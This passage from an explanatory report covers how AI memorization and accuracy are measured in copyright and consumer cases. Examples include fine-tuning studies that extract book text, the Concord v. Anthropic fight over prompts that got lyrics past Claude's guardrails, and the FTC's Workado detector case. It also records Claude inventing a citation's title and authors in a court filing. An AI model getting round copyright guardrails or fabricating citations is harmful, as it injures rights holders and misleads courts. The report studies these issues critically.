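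| Length of match | Share of covered words, Murakami fine-tuning | Share of covered words, same-author fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Multiplying the last row by the average coverage suggests that matches of 50 words or more made up roughly 3% of a typical book in the Murakami tests and about 0.6% in the same-author tests.

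Long matches made up much more of a few popular books. GPT-4o's coverage of *Coraline* was 91.9%, and matches of at least 50 words made up 68.9% of the whole book. For *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight* the figure was 43.6%. The study could therefore be very useful to a lawyer for Neil Gaiman, who wrote *Coraline*, but a lawyer for a less popular novelist would need that novelist's own results, because high coverage could consist almost entirely of five-word phrases.

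### Cooper's objections

Cooper accepts that the model memorized the long passages. A model can't produce 200 consecutive words of a novel by luck. He also finds it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorization, and he helped write an earlier study that used it to extract pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT.

He complains that those long passages make the coverage figure look more credible than it is. Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, before they call it extraction. A fluent writer could match five words by accident. In 24 of the study's 243 results (81 books on three models), coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output repeated more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was supposed to reproduce.

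The prompts may also reveal the text. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "Nora left the keys on the hall table and went out," and the summary reads "Nora leaves her keys on the table in the hall before going out." A model that has never seen the novel could easily write "Nora left the keys on the hall table." Those eight words match the novel but share no run of five words with the summary, so the program removes nothing and counts all eight as memorized. Cooper also found an instruction in the study's code, not mentioned in the paper, for GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order.

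As a negative control, he wanted the same test run on books published after the models' training ended. The models can't have memorized those books, so any coverage would be a false positive. The researchers had instead run a control that changed the fine-tuning text. After fine-tuning on machine-written stories, GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, up from 6.3% before any fine-tuning, while its longest verbatim run stayed at 18 words. The version of the paper he reviewed called this "near-zero extraction". His objection is hard to fault, since the same score would count as a fifth of a book in the main results.

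Cooper also objected that the paper did not report what the experiments cost, a point he had raised with the researchers by email in March, before they released it. He estimates that GPT-4o's outputs alone cost $11,500 to $14,400, or about $140 to $180 per book. This is his weakest objection, since the researchers needed 100 attempts per excerpt to measure memorization and a reader might settle for a few. But a reader would also need the book to write the summaries and to separate the author's words from the invented text around them, so it is hard to accept the paper's suggestion that such outputs "could well substitute for the source works", at least for people who don't already own them.

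### What the revised paper adds

The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* does not mention Cooper's note, but it has some of what he said was missing, including the breakdown by match length, which largely confirms his suspicion about short matches. The paper now calls the gains from machine-written stories "marginal", which still understates them, since the score tripled.

Liu and colleagues also report a "chance floor", which is how much of a book is covered by outputs generated for an unrelated book. The average was 11.1%, well below the 35.2% and 48.5% in the main tests. This is useful evidence that common English phrases can't explain most of the coverage. But the control doesn't test whether prompts leaked a book's text, because its prompts described a different book from the one being scored.

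The researchers also compared how much of an excerpt's wording appeared in its summary with the longest match in any of the 100 outputs. Across 73,170 cases, the correlations were close to zero. This is a good reason to think that the summaries did not cause the long matches, though Cooper never claimed that they did. The correlations provide little evidence about matches of five to nine words.

The study's best defense is probably that ordinary GPT-4o averaged only 7.4% coverage when given the same kind of summaries. If the summaries leaked a lot of text, that score should have been higher. Cooper responds to this kind of argument that fine-tuning on novels might teach a model to turn a detailed summary into novel-like wording, whether or not it has memorized the book. Memorization and this learned skill are both reasonable explanations, and an experiment with newer books could show how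 much each contributes.

### Matched comparisons

That experiment is a matched comparison. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used one to set the thresholds in their July 2026 study of Llama. Their control for *The Hunger Games* was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which is in the same series but came out after Llama 3.1's training ended. The two books share an author, a style and some characters, but the model could have memorized only the older one.

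The tester then runs both books through the same model, with the same settings, kind of prompt and scoring rule. If the prompts leak text, they leak it for both books, so the control's score rises too. The tester uses the control's score to set a threshold and claims memorization only for passages that score above it. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and *Sunrise on the Reaping* from 2025, so Liu and colleagues could have used that book as a control for GPT-4o's 79.2% coverage of *The Hunger Games*.

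A control is worth running even when a result looks obvious. Some researchers had argued that a model has memorized a sentence if they can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it, and they found one for Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing all the shots you don't take. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues repeated this on Llama 2 13B. They then found a shorter prompt for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, which Llama 2 couldn't have memorized because it was released years earlier. The model may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but this method can't prove it.

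Controls can also fail. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama certainly had the chance to memorize, so the researchers removed such passages before setting the threshold. Leaving them in would have made the threshold too high and hidden some real memorization, though that error would at least have been on the cautious side.

### The conformal test with 99 controls

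Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues turned the comparison into a statistical test for passages drawn from a large collection. Each passage gets a score, such as the probability that the model will produce it. The passage under suspicion is the candidate, and *N* is the number of control passages. The conformal *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (*N* + 1).

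A small *p* means almost no unseen passages scored as well as the candidate. Before looking at any scores, the tester chooses a false-positive rate and claims memorization only if *p* is no higher than that rate.

With 99 controls, the denominator of *p* is 100, so at a rate of 5% the candidate passes if *p* is at most 5/100. This happens when no more than four controls score at least as high as the candidate, so it must beat the fifth-highest control. If it only ties with that control, five controls score at least as high, *p* is 6/100, and the tester makes no claim.

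If the model never saw the candidate, and the tester chose it in the same way as the controls, its score is one more draw from the same pool. The candidate is then equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking, however the language model works, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five.

The test needs enough controls. With only ten, the lowest possible *p* is 1/11, or about 9%, so no candidate could pass at the 5% level. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

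### The Wikipedia experiment

The researchers tried this on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, so they could check what the data contained. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its continuation under greedy decoding matched the original word for word.

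| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor from the controls | Floor as a share of the training rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | About 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | About 5% |

At 10 tokens, nearly a quarter of the apparent memorization could be due to predictable text. An expert who tested only training passages would have reported the whole 7.54% as memorization. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced 37 of the 5,000 training passages and only one control, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

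The 10-token test finds ten times as many matches as the 50-token test, but it provides weaker evidence. When the researchers scored passages by probability and set the false-positive rate at about 0.1%, the memorization rate after subtracting false positives was 2.64% for 50-token continuations and 1.06% for 10-token ones. Ten tokens are about seven or eight words, roughly as long as most of the matches in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. The two procedures differ too much for the 24% to apply directly to that study, but it gives a sense of how large the problem can be.

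### What a passing score does not certify

The 5% false-positive rate applies to each passage separately. An expert who tests 2,000 passages should expect about 100 false claims of memorization even if the model has memorized none of them. If a jury saw only the ten highest-scoring passages and wasn't told how many were tested, those errors would look like proof.

The result also depends on how well the controls match. Arthur Conan Doyle can't write new Sherlock Holmes stories, so a tester would have to use recent mysteries by other writers as controls, and some of the difference in scores might come from Doyle's style. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues think such claims are still worth making if the tester says what the controls were. That seems right, but an opposing expert should be free to try different controls.

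Copyright suits are harder because they usually concern particular books. Passages from one book are not a random sample from a large collection, so the conformal guarantee doesn't apply. For single books, the researchers used the highest score in the control book as the threshold. This rule is sensible but has no certified false-positive rate, so a judge who asks for the known error rate under *Daubert* won't get a single number. As the next best option, the expert could offer the full set of scores from both books.

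As with Llama, a passage that fails the test may still be memorized, and one that passes may never reach a user.

### The expert who asked ChatGPT

A federal judge in San Francisco may soon have to decide how much of this checking the law requires. In the *Mosaic* litigation, authors accuse Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML of using pirated books to develop language models. One of the authors' experts relied on another language model to conclude that a model had memorized their works.

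The companies want him excluded because, they argue, prompting ChatGPT and "parroting" its answers doesn't make someone an expert, according to *Mosaic Copyright Defendants* (2026), in Mealey's. The authors reply that he is an expert in training and using language models, that the bar for admissibility is low, and that using a model as a judge is no reason to exclude him, as Mealey's reported in *Authors* (2026).

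Developers routinely use language models as graders, so it would be strange to exclude the method in every case. Alder's 0.4% figure came from such a grader. But the paper describes the bar as low, which fits poorly with Rule 702's more-likely-than-not standard. Ordinary software can find verbatim copying without any judgment. An expert needs a language model only for looser kinds of similarity, where mistakes are more likely and an error rate matters more.

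He could measure that rate by giving the judging model the same task for books that the tested model can't have seen. If the judging model flagged 10% of those passages as memorized and 12% of the plaintiffs', the finding would be nearly worthless. If the figures were 1% and 12%, the companies would have a hard time dismissing it. The plaintiffs also say that the model memorized their "styles", which makes the opinion harder to test. Two writers can have similar styles without either copying the other, and copyright generally doesn't protect a style.

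Memorization may not be the main factual dispute. Databricks argued that the complaint accused it only of copying books during early development of its model DBRX, not in the actual training. Judge Charles Breyer let the claim proceed, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Breyer denies motion to dismiss in lawsuit v. Databricks and Mosaic* (2026). If Databricks copied the books only for early experiments, the finished model might have memorized none of them, and even a perfect test for memorization would not show whether the copying happened. Chat GPT Is Eating the World also reported that Breyer has moved the hearing on summary judgment and the challenges to experts from October 30 to December 18, 2026.

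### The dilution study

Tuhin Chakrabarty, who co-wrote *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, also co-wrote a disputed paper on market dilution, the argument that Judge Chhabria found most promising in *Kadrey*. That argument doesn't depend on memorization, because a model could flood the market with entirely new sentences.

Authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York tried to use a dilution study, apparently the same paper, through a supplemental report by their expert Michael Lasinski. On October 6, 2026, Judge Sidney Stein struck the report and barred them from relying on the study, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). The law firm that filed the authors' response in New York also represents the *Mosaic* plaintiffs and has notified Breyer of the paper.

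Stein's order is one paragraph long. Judges often strike supplemental reports because they arrive too late, so the order is poor evidence that the study is wrong. But because of the order, Stein will probably decide the New York case without the study. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2026) also argues that copyright law doesn't recognize dilution as a harm. If OpenAI is right, even an excellent study would not help the authors.

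Stein must also decide how much weight to give unusual uses of a model. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that a court should judge whether a use is transformative by the model's outputs "under realistic conditions". On that view, a fine-tuned model that needs a detailed summary of every page is weak evidence about ChatGPT. But Liu and colleagues fairly point out that developers sell fine-tuning to the public and that courts have given weight to safeguards against copying. In the Google Books case, the appeals court noted that poorly secured copies could harm the market for the originals, no matter how useful the project was.

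The study's own results suggest that the safeguards are uneven. Llama 3.1 405B had coverage as high as 92% as a base model, 10.5–24.5% after assistant training, and 49.7–80.3% after the researchers fine-tuned it on Murakami. All the problems with the coverage measure apply to these numbers, but short phrases alone are unlikely to explain such a large change. Google's filter, by contrast, often blocked Gemini's output even after fine-tuning.

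The motions were still pending in November, when Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

### GEMA and Getty

The conflicting German and English rulings on whether a model contains copies of its training data came within days of each other in November 2025.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich judges relied heavily on computer science research, as Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues note in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026). The judges inferred from ChatGPT's outputs that the song lyrics were in the model, and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. Researchers insist on 50 tokens for the same reason. This reasoning works well for a whole verse but badly for a single line full of common words.

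In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the English High Court relied on technical experts' testimony when it found that Stable Diffusion did not store its training data. Getty had got the model to produce its trademark, but its prompts copied the exact grammar and structure of real Getty captions. According to Haviv and colleagues, the court treated this dependence on outside information as a limitation. The court's concern resembles the objection to detailed plot summaries, although a caption describes a picture and can't contain it.

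The two judgments disagree about the facts less than their results suggest. The court in *GEMA* had song lyrics that a chatbot had repeated, while the English court in *Getty* had expert evidence that an image model stored no images. Liu and colleagues think the English court might have ruled differently if it had seen proof that the weights retained copies. A finding about one model and one kind of work is poor evidence about others, so a developer shouldn't cite *Getty* as proof that language models store nothing, and a novelist shouldn't cite *GEMA* as proof that a model has memorized her book.

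Lemley and Cooper explain that if the weights legally contain a copy of a book, downloading them makes another copy, even if nobody ever asks the model for the text. Liu and colleagues add that the developer could then face claims in every country where it distributes the model, including countries with stricter laws than the country where training took place. In the United States, the developer could still argue fair use.

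### Memorization and infringement

Haviv and colleagues argue that even a sound proof of memorization doesn't prove infringement. Under US law, a plaintiff must also show that the defendant copied protected expression from a protected work, and the defendant must have no valid exception such as fair use. A model might memorize a list of facts or a nineteenth-century poem without infringing copyright. Five-word phrases are also weak evidence of infringement, since most are too short and ordinary for copyright to protect, whether or not the model memorized them.

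Infringement is also possible without verbatim memorization. Copyright in a novel can cover its characters and the structure of its plot, so a model could produce an infringing sequel without repeating any of the novel's sentences. None of the tests described so far would detect that infringement.

More controversially, they claim that extracting a text from a model doesn't show that the model holds a copy of it. They compare the weights to an encrypted PDF that nobody has the key to, which contains all the information in a document but arguably isn't a copy of it. They also point out that the person running the test often supplies much of what comes out. This is persuasive for a passage that the model has a 10⁻²¹ probability of producing, and for fragments that appear only after the model is given a summary of the page. It is much less persuasive for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*,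 because Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the book almost perfectly from its first few words, and anyone who downloads that model can extract it the same way.

Haviv and colleagues want researchers to test outputs for legally relevant similarity instead of looking for memorization in general. That would suit a dispute over what a chatbot shows its users, but it would not settle a claim about how the developer got the books. Memorization is often only indirect evidence of that too. Liu and colleagues found 80 of their 81 test books in at least one of two pirated collections, and argued that the models had probably trained on full copies. In support, they reported that about 90% of the extracted passages longer than 150 words did not appear in two large collections of web text. When they ignored differences in capitalization and punctuation, only about 13% were missing, so a model could have picked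 up many of the passages from ordinary websites. A developer's download records would be much better evidence of how it got the books.

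## Concord v. Anthropic and the sampling and disclosure of prompts

In October 2023, music publishers belonging to Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train its assistant, Claude. The suit now covers 499 songs. The publishers say that Claude reproduced their lyrics on request, which would give them evidence the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked. For much of 2025, the two sides argued about the method for measuring how often Claude did so.

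In *Kadrey*, the judge had only the experts' finished results. In *Concord*, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen, who handles evidence disputes for District Judge Eumi Lee, questioned both sides' statistical experts, chose a sample size and made the publishers count their failed prompts.

### User logs and investigators' prompts

Anthropic keeps logs of users' prompts and Claude's responses, which can show how often users ask for lyrics and what they get. The logs can't show how Claude would have responded to a request nobody made, so a song's absence from them is no evidence that Claude would have withheld its lyrics.

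The publishers' investigators wrote their own prompts, so their results show what Claude could produce but not whether any customer wanted it. An investigator can also try wording that a customer would never think of. The customer suing Alder could use both the pharmacy's logs, which would show how many people asked about warfarin and ibuprofen, and her expert's prompts, which would show what answer they were likely to get.

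Only Anthropic had the logs, so the publishers needed a court order to see them. In March 2025 the court told Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant" sample of the hundreds of millions of prompt-output pairs recorded on Claude.ai from September 22, 2023 to March 22, 2024. Chen (2025), a data scientist at Anthropic, pointed out in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* that "statistically significant" usually describes the result of a hypothesis test. Chen took the court to mean a sample large enough to estimate how often users asked for lyrics.

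### How many records the court needed

Chen used a standard formula for large populations:

*n* = *Z*²(1 − *p*) / (*E*²*p*)

Here *n* is the number of records, *p* is the share of records expected to be requests for lyrics, *E* is the margin of error, and *Z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Anthropic assumed that *p* was 0.006%, or about one record in 16,700. The publishers accepted that figure only for this calculation.

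The margin is relative to the rate, so a 25% margin on a rate of 0.006% gives a range of 0.0045% to 0.0075%. If the margins had been in percentage points, even the publishers' 5% would have been more than 800 times the rate.

Because *p* is so small, the expected number of lyric requests in the sample is about (1.96 / *E*)². This number determines the precision of the estimate. The sample includes millions of other records only because lyric requests are so rare.

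| Proposal | Relative margin | Records | Expected lyric requests | Range around 0.006% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers | 5% | 24.5 million | About 1,470 | 0.0057% to 0.0063% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 1 million | About 60 | 0.0045% to 0.0075% |
| Court | 11.3% | 5 million | About 300 | 0.0053% to 0.0067% |

The formula actually gives 25.6 million records for a 5% margin. The publishers may have made a small correction for the limited number of records in the logs.

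In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Sampling Protocol to Address Publishers' RFPs 50-51* (2025), the publishers argued that a million records were too few to catch rarer events, such as a founder of Anthropic using Claude to search for their lyrics. This was a poor reason for a bigger random sample, because if the logs held 500 million records, even a sample of 24.5 million would have only about a 5% chance of including any particular one. A keyword search would be a much better way to find it. Anthropic replied that the publishers had alleged that "countless" users asked Claude for lyrics, but were now treating such requests as rare as lightning strikes.

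Van Keulen settled the matter in her *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, May 23, 2025). At the hearing, the publishers' expert had accepted margins from 5% to 25% and Chen had accepted 10% to 50%, so both accepted anything from 10% to 25%. Van Keulen chose about 11.3%. The formula gives that margin for exactly five million records, so she probably started from that round number.

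Her choice was sensible for estimating how common lyric requests were. The publishers' proposal would have required nearly five times as many records to narrow the range by about 0.0004 percentage points on each side. But the assumed rate was a guess made without a pilot sample. If the true rate were 0.001%, five million records would contain only about 50 lyric requests, and the margin of error would be 28% of that rate.

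### What the sample can show

The 11.3% margin applies to the share of all records that are lyric requests. The publishers also wanted to know how often Claude's guardrails failed to stop it from reproducing copyrighted text, which can be measured only from the lyric requests. If Claude supplied lyrics in 150 of 300 requests, the failure rate would be 50%, give or take about 6 percentage points. With Anthropic's 60 requests, the uncertainty would have been about 13 points.

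Van Keulen ordered Anthropic to draw half the records at random from the 27 days up to the filing of the suit and half from the five months afterward. The even split makes it easier to compare Claude's behavior in the two periods, which matters because the publishers say Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued. Each half should contain about 150 lyric requests, so the margin of error for each half alone is about 16%.

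The even split makes a simple average misleading. Suppose lyric requests made up 0.010% of records before the suit and 0.002% afterward. The rate across the whole sample would be 0.006%. But if only a tenth of all the records came from the earlier period, the true overall rate would be 0.0028%. An expert therefore has to weight each half by the traffic it represents.

The sample also lets each side choose the denominator that suits it. If Claude supplied lyrics in 240 of the 300 requests, it did so in 80% of lyric requests but only 0.0048% of all records. The first figure is the better measure of the guardrails, and the second is the better measure of how much people used Claude for lyrics. Even at 0.0048%, 500 million records would include 24,000 such outputs. A developer that reports only the smaller percentage is doing what Alder did when it averaged a few questions about drug combinations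 into a much larger set.

### The citation in Chen's declaration

The publishers also asked van Keulen to strike Chen's declaration because it cited an article that did not appear to exist. Anthropic's lawyers admitted that they had used Claude to format at least three citations, and that Claude had given a real article a fictitious title and the wrong authors. The link was correct, and a manual check had missed the error.

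Van Keulen called this "a plain and simple AI hallucination" but thought it less serious than it first appeared, because a person had found the real article through a Google search. She struck only paragraph 9, where Chen had written that statisticians widely accept a 25% margin for extremely rare events. She added that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration and that this factored into her conclusion.

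The arithmetic in the declaration was still correct, and anyone can check the formula without trusting Chen. But whether 25% is precise enough for a lawsuit depends on expert judgment, which the declaration supported partly with the false citation.

### The failed prompts

In *Concord*, the developer sought its opponents' test records, whereas defendants in the TrueAllele cases had sought the developer's source code. By May 2025 the publishers had produced 4,659 prompts and outputs that they relied on. Anthropic wanted the rest, arguing that the publishers could not credibly claim lyrics were easy to get if each success had taken hundreds of attempts.

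The publishers relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that a party prepares for litigation. Inside Class Actions' *A closer look the discoverability of artificial intelligence prompts* (2026) explains that the doctrine has two levels. An opponent can get "fact" work product by showing that it substantially needs the material and can't reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere. "Opinion" work product, which reveals a lawyer's thinking, has almost absolute protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), another judge in the same district had treated lawyers' ChatGPT prompts as opinion work product because they show how the lawyers thought about questioning the model.

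Van Keulen agreed with *Tremblay* in May and refused Anthropic's request as too broad, but left it free to make a narrower one. A party can lose the protection by using part of its work as evidence while withholding the rest. But at that stage the publishers had offered their outputs only as examples of infringement, and it was not yet clear how they would prove that lyrics were easy to get.

By October the publishers had made clear that they would use their investigators' successes to show that the guardrails failed. On October 12, Van Keulen found a "limited and narrow waiver," according to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025). She ordered the publishers to disclose overall figures for their investigation and three counts for the five-million-record sample: how many records were their own prompts, how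 many of those prompts had produced lyrics, and how many had triggered the guardrails or otherwise failed.

Those counts are also needed to interpret the sample. Suppose the investigators had entered 2,000 prompts in the weeks before the suit, and Anthropic had drawn one in every 20 records from that period. The sample would include about 100 of their prompts and roughly 150 requests for lyrics from ordinary users. An expert who didn't know how many came from the investigators would overstate customers' demand for lyrics by two-thirds.

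Anthropic had asked for the investigators' usernames so it could remove their prompts itself. Van Keulen refused, because Anthropic could have used the usernames to look up all the investigators' prompts in its logs.

*Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reported that in early November she extended the three counts to about 15,000 other records that Anthropic had found by searching for the songs' titles and lyrics. The publishers objected that these records were not a random sample and that the counts could mislead. They were right that keyword search results can't be used to estimate a rate for all users, but the counts would still show how many of the examples came from the publishers themselves.

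### The December 2025 order

Van Keulen considered the issue again on December 18. According to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part*, the publishers now planned to have their investigator and employees testify that they had got lyrics past the guardrails with prompts that "anyone could do". She reasoned that Anthropic had to compare successful and failed prompts to cross-examine these witnesses properly, and that it also needed to know whether the investigators had used tricks to defeat the guardrails.

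| The publishers' prompts | What they had to disclose |
|---|---|
| Prompts they relied on in their filings | The prompts and outputs |
| Other prompts from before the suit | Counts only |
| Prompts that investigators and client witnesses entered after the suit began | Every prompt and output, including failures, plus counts |
| Prompts that lawyers wrote after the suit began and did not pass to those witnesses | No prompts or outputs |
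| Their own prompts in the five-million-record sample | Counts by type of result |

*Split decision*, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reported that a prompt a lawyer drafted and gave to an investigator counted as the investigator's. Van Keulen treated the earlier prompts differently because the publishers said they would use them mainly to show that lyrics were easy to get and that Anthropic had infringed willfully. She thought Anthropic could answer those points with the ratio of successes to failures and did not need to see the lawyers' strategy.

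She wrote that if the publishers were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic was "entitled to discover the ...". A thousand outputs containing lyrics represent a success rate of 80% if they came from 1,250 attempts, but 1% if they came from 100,000.

The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a success, especially when Claude had invented some of the words. Van Keulen therefore required separate counts of clear successes, disputed outputs, guardrail refusals and other harmless answers. If 1,000 prompts produced 300 clear successes and 200 disputed outputs, the success rate would be 30% if the disputed outputs counted as failures and 50% if they counted as successes. Publishing each count lets readers calculate the rate themselves, as it does with firearms examiners' inconclusive answers.

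The number of attempts matters much less when the claim is only that something happened. If Claude reproduced a whole song once in 10,000 attempts, it still reproduced the song. The publishers needed that number only when they also argued that anyone could get the lyrics or that the guardrails did not work.

### Whether the rule binds developers

Van Keulen's reasoning applies whichever side did the testing. If Anthropic's witness testified that the guardrails had blocked 1,000 prompts, the publishers could fairly demand to know how many others got through. Similarly, if a test found no failures, the reader needs to know the number of attempts to work out how high the true failure rate could be.

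A developer's routine tests should be easier to obtain than the publishers' prompts. Alder's engineers tested Alder 2 in March to decide whether to release it, not to prepare for a lawsuit, so the work-product doctrine generally wouldn't apply. The injured customer could ask for the results of every run, but Alder could still object to the cost or ask for a protective order.

But the *Concord* orders have limited legal force. They are one magistrate judge's discovery rulings, which other courts may follow but don't have to. They also apply only to a party that uses its tests in a lawsuit. If Alder published its 0.4% without mentioning any worse results, these orders would not require it to correct the report.

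A careful litigant could also exploit the line between lawyers and investigators. Alder's lawyers could privately try 20 sets of questions, then give an expert only the set on which Alder 2 did best. The expert's records would not show the earlier failures. Plaintiffs could use the same method to find prompts that always produce lyrics. A court could prevent this by requiring a count of all attempts, including the lawyers' own, and the count would reveal little about the lawyers' strategy. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) already warns companies that AI testing can become a "discovery trap" with a numerator and denominator problem.

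Experts may also have to disclose their prompts. In 2026 a federal court ordered an expert for the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, to hand over the AI prompts she had used to sort through the defendants' documents. Mayer Brown (2026) called it apparently the first decision to treat an expert's prompts as part of her method. As of June, the order was on hold while the district court considered an objection. If it is upheld and other courts follow it, Alder's expert could not present 300 clean answers and keep her other prompts secret, though the lawyers' earlier experiments might still be protected from disclosure.

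### Summary judgment in 2026

The publishers used their investigation mainly to prove copying. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in March, they said that Claude produced exact or nearly exact lyrics to all 499 songs in response to direct requests. They also cited dozens of indirect requests that produced lyrics. A linguist, Robert Leonard, compared the outputs with the originals. The publishers argued that giving copies to a copyright owner's investigator is infringement as a matter of law. If they are right, the number of failed attempts does not affect this part of their case.

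Anthropic answered in April that many of the outputs came from prompts by the publishers' own agents, and that it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them. It also argued that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). On that theory, the outputs from the agents' prompts would prove very little, since a copyright owner can't infringe its own copyright. Records of other users would then matter much more, and the publishers had said they would rely on some of the 15,000 records that Anthropic found by keyword.

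The publishers also argued in August that Claude's answers showed why Anthropic had copied the lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied in September that it had needed nearly all public web text and had collected lyrics only as a byproduct, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). Neither kind of test can settle the purpose of the copying, because a model may repeat lyrics whether or not its developer wanted it to. Anthropic's internal records from the time of training would be better evidence.

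Lee heard arguments on October 21, 2026 but did not rule that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that she suggested "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use and asked how to "slice and dice" the case. At another hearing on October 30, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She did not rule at that hearing either. Five days later, Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported a dismissal in a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs, in which the publishers may amend their complaint.

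## Accuracy claims before consumer-protection authorities

Most accuracy figures for AI products appear in advertising and never come before a judge. If Alder put "99.6% safe" on its website, a pharmacy might buy the assistant without asking where the number came from. American consumer law requires a company to have good evidence for an objective claim before making it, a rule known as substantiation.

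The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for a claim before they publish it. The FTC enforces this rule under a law against deceptive practices and reaffirmed it in a 1984 policy statement. The amount of evidence required depends on the product and the claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing it, and what experts in the field would expect. A company can therefore break the law by advertising an accuracy figure it never checked, even if nobody knows the product's true accuracy.

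### Workado's 98% accurate detector

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, sold a tool that highlights sentences likely to have been written by AI. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other systems, and claimed to have trained the detector on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia. Unlimited use cost $49 a month.

According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, which became final in August 2025, the company had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for free. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% accuracy figure from the students' results on academic text. The students had also published much worse results for other kinds of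 writing.

The table combines figures from the complaint with figures from the students' page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That page lists the accuracy on abstracts as 98.2%. The last row is calculated on the assumption that half of each test set was human writing and that both non-academic figures came from the same test.

| Result | Research abstracts | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
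| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 74.5% at best |
| AI-written texts caught | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| Human texts wrongly flagged | About 3% | About 4% |

When the FTC announced the settlement in April 2025, it gave the detector's accuracy on general text as 53%, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But the 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught, not its overall accuracy. A coin toss would also flag half of the human-written texts, while the detector seems to have flagged about one in 25.

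The relevant accuracy figure depends on the customer. If nine in ten of the texts a customer submits are AI-written, the detector will be right about 57% of the time. If only one in ten is, it will be right about 92% of the time but still miss nearly half of the AI-written texts. Workado sold mainly to marketers who wanted to know whether their AI-written copy would pass as human, so the FTC's 53% is fairly close to the accuracy they got. A teacher deciding whether to accuse a student would care more about the false-positive rate, and student essays may differ from the texts in both test sets.

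The FTC also called the students' work "independent testing". The students were independent of Workado, but they were testing their own model. They had no subscriptions to sell, and they published the bad results along with the good ones, which gave the FTC most of its case.

### How the text explains the gap

A detector of this kind learns whatever features separate the two sets of text it trains on. Research abstracts are short and formal, and most follow a similar order. ChatGPT's imitations probably shared phrasing patterns that the detector could learn. A product page written by Claude has few of those patterns. If the detector tends to label text as human when it doesn't find them, that would explain why nearly all the extra errors were AI text that it missed.

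The students labeled their 98.2% result "in-domain", meaning that the test texts came from the same kind of source as the training texts. They kept the two sets separate, so the model had not already seen the test texts, but the result doesn't show how well it would do on a different kind of writing. The students had also trained a detector on Wikipedia introductions. Workado advertised that its detector was trained on Wikipedia, but it used the students' detector trained on abstracts.

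This weakness is common among detectors, which often become less accurate on new subjects, on paraphrased text and on text from AI systems they weren't trained on (Kampouridis, 2026, *Out-of-distribution detection of machine generated text*). Workado itself offered a tool that paraphrased AI text to make it undetectable, so a realistic test would have included text paraphrased by that tool.

An AI-text detector could do well on a test made of Wikipedia articles and still do badly on what Wikipedia's editors actually produce. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) point out in *TSM-Bench* that most tests of detectors use articles that an AI wrote from scratch, whereas Wikipedia's editors often use AI for narrower jobs such as summarizing. The resulting text looks more like human writing.

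Under *Daubert*, this would be a problem of fit. The students' measurement may have been sound for abstracts, but marketers could learn very little from it.

### What Workado agreed to

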